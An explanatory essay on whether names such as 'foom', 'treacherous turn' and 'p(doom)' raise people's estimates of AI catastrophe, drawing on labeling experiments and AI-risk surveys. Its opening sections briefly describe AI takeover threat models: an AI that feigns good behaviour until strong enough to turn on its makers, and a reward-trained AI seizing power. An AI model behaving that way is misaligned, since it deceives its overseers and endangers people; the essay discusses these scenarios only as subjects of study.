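# Has the vocabulary of AI risk changed how likely people think catastrophe is?

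## What is the claim about names, and what would count as evidence for it?

Advanced artificial intelligence might cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. A small group of writers has argued about whether and how it will since the early 2000s, and many more people have joined them since ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Much of the early argument took place on blogs and on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, where participants named the failures they had in mind. "Foom" is a runaway process in which an AI improves its own design, each improvement speeds up the next, and the system goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it before anyone can react. A "treacherous turn" happens when an AI that behaved well while it was weak turns on its makers because it has become strong enough to win. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden jump in which an AI's abilities carry over to many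 new fields at once, but the training that kept its behaviour acceptable does not.

Some critics suspect that names like these have made people more confident that the events will happen than the arguments alone would have. This is a claim about credence, the probability a person gives to a statement being true. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction has a credence of 10% in that outcome.

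"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, applies it to an "AI-caused existential catastrophe" and reports that prominent researchers' estimates range from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 99% (Roman Yampolskiy). Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists several other meanings, including the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, the chance that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds a superintelligence. A commenter on King's post gives an invented example. Alice says 90% and means that humanity loses control of its future. Bob says 5% and means that AI kills everyone, although he too thinks loss of control is very likely. Their numbers are far apart even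 though they hardly disagree about what will happen. An average p(doom) can therefore change because people have started using the term differently, even if nobody's view of the future has changed.

### Who says that names inflate belief, and who disagrees

The general complaint is that people reify named ideas, which means they treat a hypothesis or an abstraction as established because it has a name. *Against naming things and so on*, a LessWrong post about the forum's taste for jargon, lists reification among nine drawbacks of naming and warns readers that they will "treat your named ideas as more concrete than they are". Scientists do this as well. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) describes a "nominal fallacy" and gives gravity as an example. Physicists can describe gravity's effects quite accurately without clearly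 understanding what it is, but the word makes it sound like settled knowledge.

Alex Turner, who works on making AI systems safe, makes the claim about AI risk most bluntly in *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), where he writes that much of the argument for AI accidents "comes down to a set of subtle word games". He cites an old memo, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, in which the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked programmers who call the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND and then feel they are close to a program that understands. McDermott advised them to rename the loop G0034 and see whether they could still convince anybody that it understands.

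Turner criticizes words such as "reward", "agent", "utility" and "power-seeking", which carry connotations from psychology, economics or ordinary speech. He does not list foom, the treacherous turn or the sharp left turn. His complaint is therefore similar to the suspicion about memorable names, but evidence for one is only partly evidence for the other. His evidence is personal experience. He repeatedly heard people use words he thought misleading, talked with them, and found mistakes in their reasoning that matched the words. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours this way himself. He also told a commenter that he had not written the essay to support the remark about word games, which was a separate belief.

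Some of the replies come closer to a claim about how likely people think catastrophe is. One commenter on *Dreams of AI alignment* suspected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, had made at least one such mistake and become considerably more pessimistic about human survival because of it. The same commenter thought that confused terms might make other researchers too optimistic, and that people who defer to senior figures would pass on the error in either case. Another commenter compared worrying about "goal-directed optimizers" to marking a dragon on a blank map while admitting that one has never seen a dragon and cannot say what one is. Someone replied that today's AI agents already pursue goals, though rather stupidly, so the description fits something real. The oldest term to be criticized is "artificial intelligence" itself. The blog post *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat"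 vs. "Sexy murder poet"* suggests that there would be "many fewer myths to contend with" if researchers had settled on "complex information processing" instead.

Turner's critics mostly granted that the terms are suggestive but denied that the case for risk depends on this. One critic discussed a well-known argument by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an AI trained by reward ends up seizing power. The critic said that if you replaced "reward" with a long neutral phrase about whatever produced reinforcement in training, "the argument would stand totally fine". Turner thought that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about the AI's long-term goals. Both were applying McDermott's renaming test as a thought experiment, and they got opposite results. The test also mixes the question of whether an argument holds without a word with the question of whether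 the word made readers find it more convincing. Only data on readers can answer the second question, and neither side had any.

Other people defend naming. A reply to *Against naming things and so on* points out that complicated arguments are extremely hard to make without defining and naming new concepts, and proposes that writers mark their names as temporary until they know whether the distinctions hold up. *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists* goes further and calls the reification of new distinctions "one of the most productive frontiers of human rationality", though "reification" there means making visible a difference that people had overlooked. A reader who must hold a twenty-word substitute in mind also has less attention left for finding the flaw in an argument, and a short name makes an idea easier to criticize. One of Turner's readers recommended "policing arguments rather than language",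 which means that when somebody uses a loaded term to reach a wrong conclusion, critics should unpack the term and show where the step fails.

People also disagree about the direction of the effect, and some think the names push belief down. King calls p(doom) "an extremely ineffective rhetorical tactic" because outsiders find explicit probabilities strange and take the term as a sign of group membership, so they dismiss the risk along with the word. A commenter objected that believing AI has a substantial chance of killing everyone sets a person apart far more than any abbreviation does. *Anti FOOM stop trying to make your cute pet name the thing* similarly complains that "foom", which a commenter traced to a 2008 post by the economist Robin Hanson, sounds silly. A reader disagreed, listing Brexit, YIMBY, junk bonds and unicorn as silly names that people came to take seriously.

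### Three routes from a name to a higher average

Suppose a term for AI risk spreads, and the people who use it, on average, assign a high probability to catastrophe. At least three things could explain this.

People may have thought a scenario more likely because it had a name, even though they would have encountered the same scenario without one. This is the label effect, the change in credence caused by adding a name to an otherwise identical description.

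The name may instead have drawn attention to the argument. A catchy phrase travels further than a paragraph, so more people hear of the scenario, look up the argument and find it at least partly convincing. This is the content effect, the change caused by the argument or scenario itself, whatever anyone calls it. Attention can also affect people already in the field. *Cutting AI Safety down to size*, a post by someone who moved into the field, describes "an inflation of the stakes" and says that it is easy to become more and more scared when you think about AI capabilities every day. Its complaint about inflated belief doesn't involve names.

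The last route is selection, in which people who already think catastrophe is more likely are also more likely to learn the term, but learning it doesn't change their minds. In an invented population of 1,000, 100 people put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and the other 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 8.5%. A new term then circulates in the literature that worried people like to read, and 50 people from each group learn it. The average estimate is now 22.5% among those who know the term and just under 7% among those who don't. A survey would find this threefold gap, even though the average across all 1,000 people is still 8.5%.

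Sorting can get stronger once a term signals which camp a person belongs to. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reprints a thread in which Yudkowsky says that people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign". A commenter there adds that people with a high p(doom) often recommend ignoring those with a low one, and vice versa. If the people being ignored then leave, the two camps' averages move further apart without anyone having heard a new argument.

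### An experiment with four groups

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of a label such as "the treacherous turn" is to assign people at random to four groups. The first group reads a paragraph, headed "The treacherous turn", about an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. The second reads the same paragraph without the heading. The third sees only the phrase, and the fourth sees neither the phrase nor the paragraph. Everyone then answers the same question, which doesn't use the term: how likely is it that AI causes human extinction by 2100? Because the assignment is random, differences between the group averages that are larger than chance would produce come from the texts.

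These figures are invented:

| What people read | Mean credence |
|---|---|
| Name and description | 14% |
| Description only | 13% |
| Name only | 11% |
| Neither | 10% |

The label effect is the mean for the group that read the name and description minus the mean for the group that read only the description, which is 14 − 13 = 1 percentage point. The content effect is the mean for the description-only group minus the mean for the group that read neither, which is 13 − 10 = 3 points.

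The top and bottom rows differ by 4 points, of which 3 come from the description and only 1 from the name. Outside the laboratory, this is usually the comparison available, because people who know the phrase "treacherous turn" have generally read the argument too, and the rest generally have not. Attributing the whole gap to the name can even get the sign of its effect wrong. If the top figure were 12%, as King might predict for a name that puts people off, the label effect would be −1 point, but the gap between top and bottom would still be +2.

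The name-only group is a poor test of a bare name. Participants who already know the phrase will recall the whole argument on seeing it, while those who have never met it see only two ominous words. The extra point in that row could come from the recalled argument or from the sound of the words. The group is useful mainly for checking whether a name has a different effect with an explanation than without one.

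The label effect leaves out the attention route, because the experimenter gives the description to everyone in the top two groups, whether or not a catchy name would have led them to it. One can still estimate the size of that route. For example, if a name brings the scenario to an additional fifth of the public, and reading about it adds 3 points, the public average rises by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, even if the label effect is zero.

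### Shifted is not the same as inflated

An experiment of this kind can show that a name changed how likely people think catastrophe is. To show that the name inflated their estimates, we would also need to know what probability the evidence warrants. A name that moves people from 13% to 14% makes them slightly more wrong if the evidence warrants 5%, and slightly less wrong, though for a bad reason, if it warrants 30%. People don't agree on a figure for AI catastrophe, so they tend to use their own as the standard. As one commenter told Turner, an optimist about AI will feel that the names bias people towards a false conclusion, while a pessimist will see many of the same connotations as useful pointers.

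Adding a name to an unchanged description gives the reader almost no new information, so it should barely change their estimate of how likely the scenario is. A reader can infer from an established name that other people have discussed the scenario enough to need one, and could reasonably give that a little weight. That might justify a change of a fraction of a point, but a large change would be hard to justify this way. The size of the effect also doesn't reveal its cause, which could be reification or deference to whoever coined the term.

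### How directly each kind of evidence bears on the label effect

1. **Experiments on the names of AI failures**, with the description held fixed and credence as the outcome. These measure the label effect itself.
2. **Experiments on names in other subjects**, such as medicine. They can make the right comparison, but someone has to argue that the result carries over to AI.
3. **Survey experiments on AI risk that vary the text or the question.** They assign people at random and measure credence, so they are good evidence on the content effect. They bear on names only where the name is the one thing that varies.
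4. **Message tests**, usually run for campaigns, which rank messages by how persuasive or motivating people find them. A winning message typically differs from the losers in name, tone and argument together, and "persuasive" is not a probability.
5. **Correlations between knowing a term and being worried.** Field found that the least concerned of 111 AI experts were also the least familiar with the concepts of AI safety. Persuasion, attention and selection would each produce that pattern.
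6. **Trends over time.** A term spreads and credence rises, but in the same years AI systems became far more capable, which could have caused both.
7. **Testimony**, such as Turner's account of his conversations. It is a good source of hypotheses, but the witness chose the cases and already believed the words were misleading.

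## Do names change people's judgments in experiments on other subjects?

Neither side in the dispute over Turner's essay had any data on readers. Psychologists have tested how names affect people's judgments, but they used names for odd behaviour, common illnesses and the warming of the planet, not AI failures. They usually show some people a text containing a name, show others the same text with a different name or none, and compare the answers. Many asked how satisfying an explanation was or how serious a condition seemed, which doesn't measure how likely people think something is. In at least one experiment, the same name raised ratings of seriousness and lowered estimates of likelihood.

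### A made-up name makes an explanation more satisfying

*The explanatory effect of a label* (Giffin, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo, 2017) came closest to isolating the effect of a name. In one of its stories, a man called Randy takes an expensive painting from his office because a co-worker jokingly told him to. Half of the participants read that he did this because he has "Depathapy", a tendency to imitate other people and obey commands. The other half read the same explanation without "Depathapy", a word the researchers had invented. Both versions explain very little, since they amount to saying that Randy obeyed a command because he tends to obey commands.

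The researchers wrote four such stories and recruited 160 American adults online. Each person read one version of one story and rated how satisfying the explanation was from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.40 with the name and 3.40 without it, a gap of slightly more than half a standard deviation. The same comparison defines the label effect in the four-group design, but there the outcome is credence instead of satisfaction.

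Giffin and colleagues ran two more experiments of the same size to find out why. In the second, both versions called Randy's tendency "a condition", and the name still helped (4.39 with it, 3.58 without). In the third, both versions described a condition that *causes* the tendency, and the name no longer made a significant difference. They concluded that people take a name as a sign of some hidden cause, so the name adds nothing once people know there is one. The published averages for the third experiment are 4.08 with the name and 3.74 without it, but 3.74 is probably a misprint, because the paper's own statistical tests imply about 4.3.

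The participants also rated likelihoods on the same kind of 7-point scale. Those who had seen the name thought it more likely that another person with the tendency would behave as Randy did (5.31 against 4.29). They did not think it more likely that Randy himself had obeyed commands five years ago or would do so five years from now (5.57 against 5.55), although a small difference in that direction appeared in the second experiment. The question about other people assumes that they have the tendency. The equivalent question about AI is how an AI would be likely to behave *if* it were the kind that makes a treacherous turn, and someone could give a high answer while thinking that no such AI will ever exist. Giffin and colleagues left the effect of names on judgments of probability to future research.

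In *The Explanatory Effect of a Label* (2022), a Russian team repeated the first experiment with 314 people, most of them students. The name again made the explanation more satisfying, but the effect was about half as large, accounting for 3.3% of the variation in ratings compared with 7.3% in the original. The name did not make people more likely to believe in a common cause, which counts against the original account of why names work. The Russian team suspects that a medical-sounding word leads readers to treat the behaviour as an illness and apply what they already know about illnesses.

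In a second experiment, the same team had 133 students read a story and rate it a week later. The students who had seen the name still expected other people with the tendency to behave in the same way, but they no longer found the explanation significantly more satisfying. The team argued that the effect had lasted, because the results a week later did not differ significantly from the immediate ones. A Bayesian test moderately supported this claim, but the experiment had only about a 32% chance of detecting such a difference, so it is weak evidence that a name's influence lasts a week.

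The names of AI failures usually come with far more explanation than "Depathapy" did, so the names themselves probably have less effect. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people in total. One question was why some candy gives off light when crushed, and an empty answer was that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Adding technical terms such as "charged leptons" to empty answers raised satisfaction by 0.68 points. When the answers already described each step between cause and effect, adding technical terms changed the ratings by −0.08 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Invented technical words also raised satisfaction with the empty answers, so people were not learning anything from the words themselves. They seem to have assumed that the unfamiliar words supplied the missing explanation.

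Cruz and Lombrozo also found that trying to explain the phenomenon partly corrected participants' judgments. Afterward, participants rated the empty explanations with jargon 0.42 points lower than before. If this carries over to AI, "foom" should impress people most when they have heard only the word and a sentence or two about it, and less once they have tried to explain to someone else how an AI would improve itself.

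### It helps if other people already use the name

Nobody outside the experiments had used the word "Depathapy", whereas thousands of people use the terms that Turner and others complain about. Babak Hemmatian and Steven Sloman studied the effect of such common use in four experiments published in 2018. They varied a label's "entrenchment", the degree to which a community has accepted it and uses it. People judged explanations better when the label was entrenched, even when it only named the thing it was supposed to explain. In the last two experiments, most participants could not report that entrenchment had influenced them. The researchers explain the effect by arguing that a community often does know something useful about the categories it names, so people rely on common use as a cue even when the label reflects no such knowledge.

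Hemmatian (2020) followed this up with 1,054 people and 14 diagnoses, each a set of three symptoms. People were more inclined to believe that the symptoms shared a cause when the diagnosis was commonly used, even after the researchers had told them that no causal relation existed and they had acknowledged this. *What Gives a Diagnostic Label Value?*, an abstract of the same research, reports that mental health professionals also preferred commonly used labels in circular explanations. They suppressed this preference when they could see what the experiment was varying.

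This is closer to reification than anything in the Depathapy experiments, because people believed more strongly in something behind the name after learning that it wasn't there. But the belief is about the cause of existing symptoms and is not a forecast.

In *Label Entrenchment Heuristic in Political Communities*, Molnar and Sloman found a similar effect among American partisans, again in four experiments. Participants rated a circular explanation as more informative when they thought a particular political community used its label than when they thought no community did. A term may therefore have an effect even if it is common on only one forum, provided the reader knows it is used there.

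### Medical names raise seriousness and lower expected cases

Young, Norman and Humphreys (2008), in *The Role of Medical Language in Changing Public Perceptions of Illness*, did ask for numbers that convert into probabilities. They gave each of 52 Canadian undergraduates a list of conditions, with each condition under either its everyday name or its medical name, but not both. Eight of the conditions had acquired a popular medical name only in the previous ten years or so, such as erectile dysfunction disorder for impotence and androgenic alopecia for male pattern baldness.

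For these eight conditions, the medical name raised average seriousness from 3.77 to 4.95 on a ten-point scale and made the conditions seem more like diseases. The students then estimated how many of 1,000 students their own age would have the condition in the next year. The average was 122 with the everyday name and 68 with the medical one, so the more alarming name nearly halved the estimated probability.

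Young and colleagues point out that people generally expect serious conditions to be rarer. Unfamiliarity could also explain part of the result. A student who doesn't know that androgenic alopecia is baldness can't use the bald men he has seen to judge how common it is. Half of the students also received a description of each condition, with symptoms and a figure for how common it is, and the name's effect was not significantly different for them. But with about 26 students in each half, the study could easily have missed a difference.

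Eight other conditions had carried both names for much longer, such as heart attack and myocardial infarction. Across all eight, the medical name raised the expected number of cases from 79 to 129, but across the four milder ones, it lowered the number from 201 to 105. The published test statistic is identical for the two comparisons, so at least one of them probably contains an error. Fifty-two students are too few to conclude that technical names generally make things seem less likely, but their answers do show that judgments of how serious a condition is can't be substituted for judgments of how likely it is.

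### "Global warming" and "climate change"

Schuldt, Konrath and Schwarz report the best-known experiment on a disputed subject in *"Global Warming" or "Climate Change"?* (2011). In 2009 they asked 2,267 members of an American internet panel either whether the world's temperature had been going up over the past 100 years, "a phenomenon sometimes called 'global warming'", or whether it had been changing, a phenomenon sometimes called "climate change". People answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely has not been happening" to "definitely has been happening". The scale roughly measures how likely people thought the claim was to be true, though the claim was about the past and present rather than a future event.

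| Group | Leaned towards "happening", "global warming" | Leaned towards "happening", "climate change" |
|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 67.7% | 74.0% |
| Republicans | 44.0% | 60.2% |
| Democrats | 86.9% | 86.4% |

Almost the entire effect came from Republicans. Schuldt and colleagues suggest that "global warming" is easier to doubt on a cold day and more strongly implies human causes, which conservatives have long disputed. Democrats may have had firmer opinions, or the share who believed may have had little room to rise because nearly all of them already did.

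The description changed along with the name, so the result can't be attributed to the name alone. A temperature can change by going down as well as up, so "changing" is the weaker claim, and a perfectly consistent person should find it at least as likely as "going up". Schuldt and colleagues acknowledge that the two terms technically refer to different things, but they doubt that this explains the result. The effect of the wording did not vary with education, and they would expect better-educated people to be more aware of the distinction. But people don't need a scientific education to notice that "going up" is more specific than "changing".

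Real Good Center's *Some Chilling Findings About Global Warming Surveys* (2015) describes a follow-up by Schuldt, Sungjong Roh and Schwarz. The term "global warming" again lowered belief among Republicans but not Democrats. This makes it less likely that the first result was a fluke, but the follow-up was not an independent check because two of the original researchers ran it.

### Imagining an event, or spelling it out, can change its probability

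Older experiments asked people directly about probability but varied something other than the name. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Each group then gave the candidate it had imagined winning a better chance than the other group did. Carroll (1978) found a similar effect when people imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. He explained the effect by availability, the tendency to judge an event as likely when examples of it come to mind easily.

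Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) showed that imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. They told students that an invented illness called Hyposcenia-B was spreading on their campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver and a vague sense of disorientation. Compared with students who only read about the illness, those who imagined having the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to. The illness had the same name throughout, so the name cannot explain the difference.

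A longer description can also raise a probability by reminding people of ways in which an event could happen. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built this into support theory, which they published in 1994. According to the theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

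P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s(A) is the support for the description of A and s(B) is the support for the description of B.

Suppose you ask a woman how likely her city is to have a major power cut next year. If, to use invented numbers, a power cut has a support of 2 and no power cut has a support of 8, support theory puts her answer at 2 / (2 + 8) = 20%. You ask a similar person how likely a major power cut is "because of a storm, failing equipment or anything else". The event is the same, since "anything else" covers every other cause, but the list reminds him of bad winters and old transformers. If storms have a support of 1.2, failing equipment 1.0 and anything else 0.6, his answer is 2.8 / (2.8 + 8), or about 26%. Psychologists call listing the causes in this way unpacking. Under support theory, unpacking can raise an event's total support or leave it unchanged, but not lower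 it.

Tversky and Koehler found that people gave a category a much higher total probability when they judged its parts separately. One group put the chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States was from natural causes at 58%. Others gave 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, for a total of 73%.

Sloman and colleagues (2004) then found that unpacking can also lower the estimate. People judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis or any other disease" to be less likely than death from disease. Unpacking into typical examples made no difference. They argue that people already think of the typical cases when they hear the general description, so a list of unusual ones draws their attention to weaker possibilities. In the power-cut example, somebody might hear "because of squirrels, a falling satellite or anything else". If these have supports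 of 0.3, 0.1 and 1.1, the total is 1.5 and the answer falls to about 16%.

### What this predicts for a named AI scenario

These experiments give little reason to expect that adding a name such as "the treacherous turn" to a full description of a scenario would make people think it much more likely. Technical words hardly improved complete explanations, and support theory predicts no change because a heading doesn't unpack the scenario into more specific possibilities. A bigger effect is plausible when people know only the name and a vague summary, especially if they believe that experts or a large community use the name.

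"An AI catastrophe through foom, a treacherous turn or anything else" unpacks "an AI catastrophe" into a list of scenarios. Under support theory, the list should leave the overall estimate unchanged or raise it, but the results of Sloman and colleagues suggest that it could lower the estimate for people who find these scenarios strange. Either would be a content effect, because it could occur just as well if the list described the scenarios without naming them.

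Different names might also have different effects. "Treacherous turn" suggests a familiar story of betrayal, which could make the event easier to imagine. "Sharp left turn" suggests a car, which does little to help readers picture the failure it stands for. Carroll's results suggest that readers would judge the first event more likely, and those of Sherman and colleagues suggest that they might judge the second less likely, but both predictions rest on guesses about how readers picture the two phrases.

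All of these predictions are uncertain because the experiments differ so much from the case of AI risk. Randy has already taken the painting, and the name only has to explain why, whereas AI has not caused human extinction and people disagree about whether it ever could. Students know from experience roughly how common baldness and dandruff are, but nobody has seen enough AI catastrophes to estimate a rate. A medical name also suggests that doctors have studied the condition, which is usually true. A reader who knows that "foom" comes from a blog may draw no such conclusion, or may trust the term less for that reason. And a one-point rise in satisfaction on a seven-point scale can't be converted into percentage points of p(doom).

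## Does the term or the answer format change what people say about AI risk?

Surveys about AI avoid some of these problems because they ask about AI itself, and some ask for a probability. In a few, researchers also randomly varied a term or phrase. Most of the terms were general ones such as "AI" and "robots", and swapping them barely changed people's opinions about policy. The format for giving a probability mattered much more, and in one test it changed the answers by a factor of nearly a million.

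### Swapping one general term for another

In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of GovAI, which researches AI policy, surveyed 2,000 American adults. They showed each person one of three statements at random: that AI requires careful management, that robots do, or that AI and robots do. According to GovAI's *Appendix B*, 84% agreed with the statement about AI and about 82% agreed with each of the other two. The statistical test in *Appendix C* gives a p-value of 0.146, so differences at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the term had no effect.

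The respondents didn't treat the words as synonyms. In a separate experiment in the same survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked which of ten technologies used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, showing each person only one of the four terms. 40% said industrial robots use AI, while 68% said they use robotics. For Google Search, the figures were 36% for AI and 52% for automation. The term made a significant difference for nine of the ten technologies.

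So "AI" and "robots" brought different machines to mind, but people wanted both managed carefully. This may be because hardly anybody wants a powerful technology managed carelessly. More than 80% of people agreed with the statement whatever the term, so a more alarming name couldn't raise the figure much. Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary survey results*, again found a public consensus when they repeated the question in the United States and Europe.

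Some respondents may also not have read the questions closely. Zhang and Dafoe varied the time frame of a question about job creation and job loss, and the answers for the next 10, 20 and 50 years did not differ significantly. Respondents might have expected the same balance of jobs at all three dates, or they might have overlooked the time frame. Anyone who overlooked it would probably also overlook the difference between "AI" and "AI and robots". People who rushed through the survey were also less likely to pick any kind of robot as an example of robotics.

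The polling company YouGov tested longer wording changes in April 2023. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the development of some large AI systems. YouGov randomly split 1,000 American citizens into three groups and asked whether they would support a six-month pause. Support was 57% when the question gave no background, 61% when it mentioned the letter and its signatories' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. With about 333 people in each group, chance could plausibly explain any gap smaller than 7 or 8 points.

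YouGov had used the version with the letter in an earlier poll of 20,810 adults, and 69% of them supported a pause. With the same wording, support differed by 8 points between two polls in the same month, which is more than it differed between any two of the three wordings. The earlier poll took place shortly after the letter came out, and the questions before this one were different. Either could explain the gap.

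### What people picture when they read "AI"

Even when a poll uses a single term throughout, respondents may have different things in mind. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, from the newsletter Second Raven, describes an October 2025 poll of 500 American adults that repeated a question from the polling company Ipsos. Respondents said whether they agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and an AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing. Most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, while others had thought of search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

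The respondents also differed in whose benefits they considered. Among those who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed. Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, but the poll can't show this because nobody assigned people to think about society. Those who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up lost jobs, especially as they were explaining an answer they had just given. Second Raven's replication also got a different result from the original Ipsos poll, with 50% on the side of benefits and 20% on the side of drawbacks, compared with 42% and 41%.

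Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) assigned terms at random in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*. In their first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "sophisticated statistical model", and rated the thing it referred to without any further description. The term changed how complex people thought the system was, among other things.

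In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system listens to his calls with customers and evaluates his performance. In the other, it assigns him a machine part to check. The system had one of six names, including "an algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "a robot", and the rest of the text was the same for everyone who read about the same task. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the system to make a good one. Langer and colleagues found that the term affected evaluations such as trust.

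This is close to the comparison that defines the label effect, but Langer and colleagues compared names only with each other, not with the absence of a name. The names also suggest different machines, so someone may have a good reason to trust a statistical model more than a robot to judge a phone call. Langer and colleagues expect terms to matter most when people know little else about a system, and the story includes almost nothing about how the system works. Their expectation fits the experiments on jargon, where technical words improved only the empty explanations.

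None of these experiments used "superintelligence", "p(doom)" or the name of a hypothesized failure such as "foom". They also measured opinions about policy, the balance of benefits, or trust, rather than how likely people think catastrophe is.

### Mentioning a cause of extinction

The closest available test of a named failure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the future of AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 AI researchers who took part in late 2023. Each received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

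| What would cause the extinction or disempowerment | Researchers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. Terrorists could also cause it using AI that remains under their control. The probability in the bottom row should therefore be no higher than in the top row, but its mean is 3.2 points higher and its median is twice as high. The difference in means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The medians were also 5% and 10% when AI Impacts asked the same two questions in 2022.

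The doubling of the median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small share give higher answers. The difference in means is a better guide to the size of the effect.

YouGov's second poll showed a similar pattern among the public. Before the poll mentioned any particular cause, 43% of people said they were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 66% said they were at least somewhat concerned that nuclear weapons would end the human race, and 46% said the same about AI. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned that it will end. YouGov attributes the inconsistency to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific scenario to be more likely than a general one that includes it. Support theory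 offers a similar explanation.

The 46% for AI was the same as in YouGov's first poll, although YouGov had changed the order of the questions and added eight other possible causes of extinction. A commenter on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, thought the wording of the concern question probably biased the answers. The second poll can't rule this out, because YouGov used almost the same wording.

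The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI" describes how the catastrophe would happen, so the extra 3.2 points come from its content, not from a catchy name. They suggest that people who hear about a particular failure may give it a higher probability than they give catastrophe in general. Someone who encounters "foom" with an explanation could react the same way, even if the word itself has no effect.

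### Percentages and odds

Most people who write about p(doom) give a percentage, but probabilities can also be given as odds. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public about the risk of extinction, asking some people for a percentage and others for odds of the form "1 in 1,000". Grace and colleagues report that college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI were nearly six orders of magnitude lower when given as odds, a factor of nearly a million.

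One reader discussing the result in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that people mostly see percentages attached to events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and long odds attached to things like winning the lottery. To this reader, 0.1% sounds like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 sounds like a high one, although they are the same number. People who believe extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might therefore express the same vague belief as 1% in one format and 1 in 10 million in the other.

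But the odds format may not have caused the lower estimates. People who answered in odds also saw example odds for rare events, and Grace and colleagues connect the lower estimates with these examples. Another commenter suspected that the examples mattered more than the format and proposed a test. One group would answer in percentages after seeing rare events, such as a 0.0003% lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The other would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands on tails. If the percentage group gave the lower estimates, the examples would have the stronger influence.

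It is also unclear how far the result applies to people who think about AI for a living. An employee of the Institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and among superforecasters, who have a measured record of accurate short-run forecasts and are used to working with probabilities. The person who had raised the issue agreed but said a smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 instead of a million, a 2% risk would become 1 in 500,000.

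Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. They take this as a sign that showing researchers more examples of risks would not radically lower their estimates. This is weak evidence, because a researcher can think about AI for years without comparing its dangers with lightning, a comparison that may have changed the public's answers.

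A fixed list of answers can also prevent people from giving a very low probability. In GovAI's survey, respondents chose one of seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause widespread harm within ten years. The lowest was "less than 5%", which the researchers counted as 2.5% when calculating the average. For somebody who thought the chance was 1 in 100 million, that figure was 2.5 million times too high. About 11% of respondents chose this range, and the average across everyone who gave an estimate was 45%.

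### Tasks, occupations and dates

AI Impacts also asked researchers when machines would be able to replace human workers. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and "full automation of labor" as the point at which machines could do this for every occupation. Both definitions are about what is feasible, regardless of whether anybody uses the machines.

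The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116. This gap is surprising because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

This gap of about 70 years may not be due to the label, because the two questions differed in several other ways. Only people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first had to say when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may have made it harder for them to believe that every job could soon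 be automated. Grace and colleagues also suspect that some people thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, or that, despite the instructions, some estimated when companies would adopt the machines. They don't know which explanation is right.

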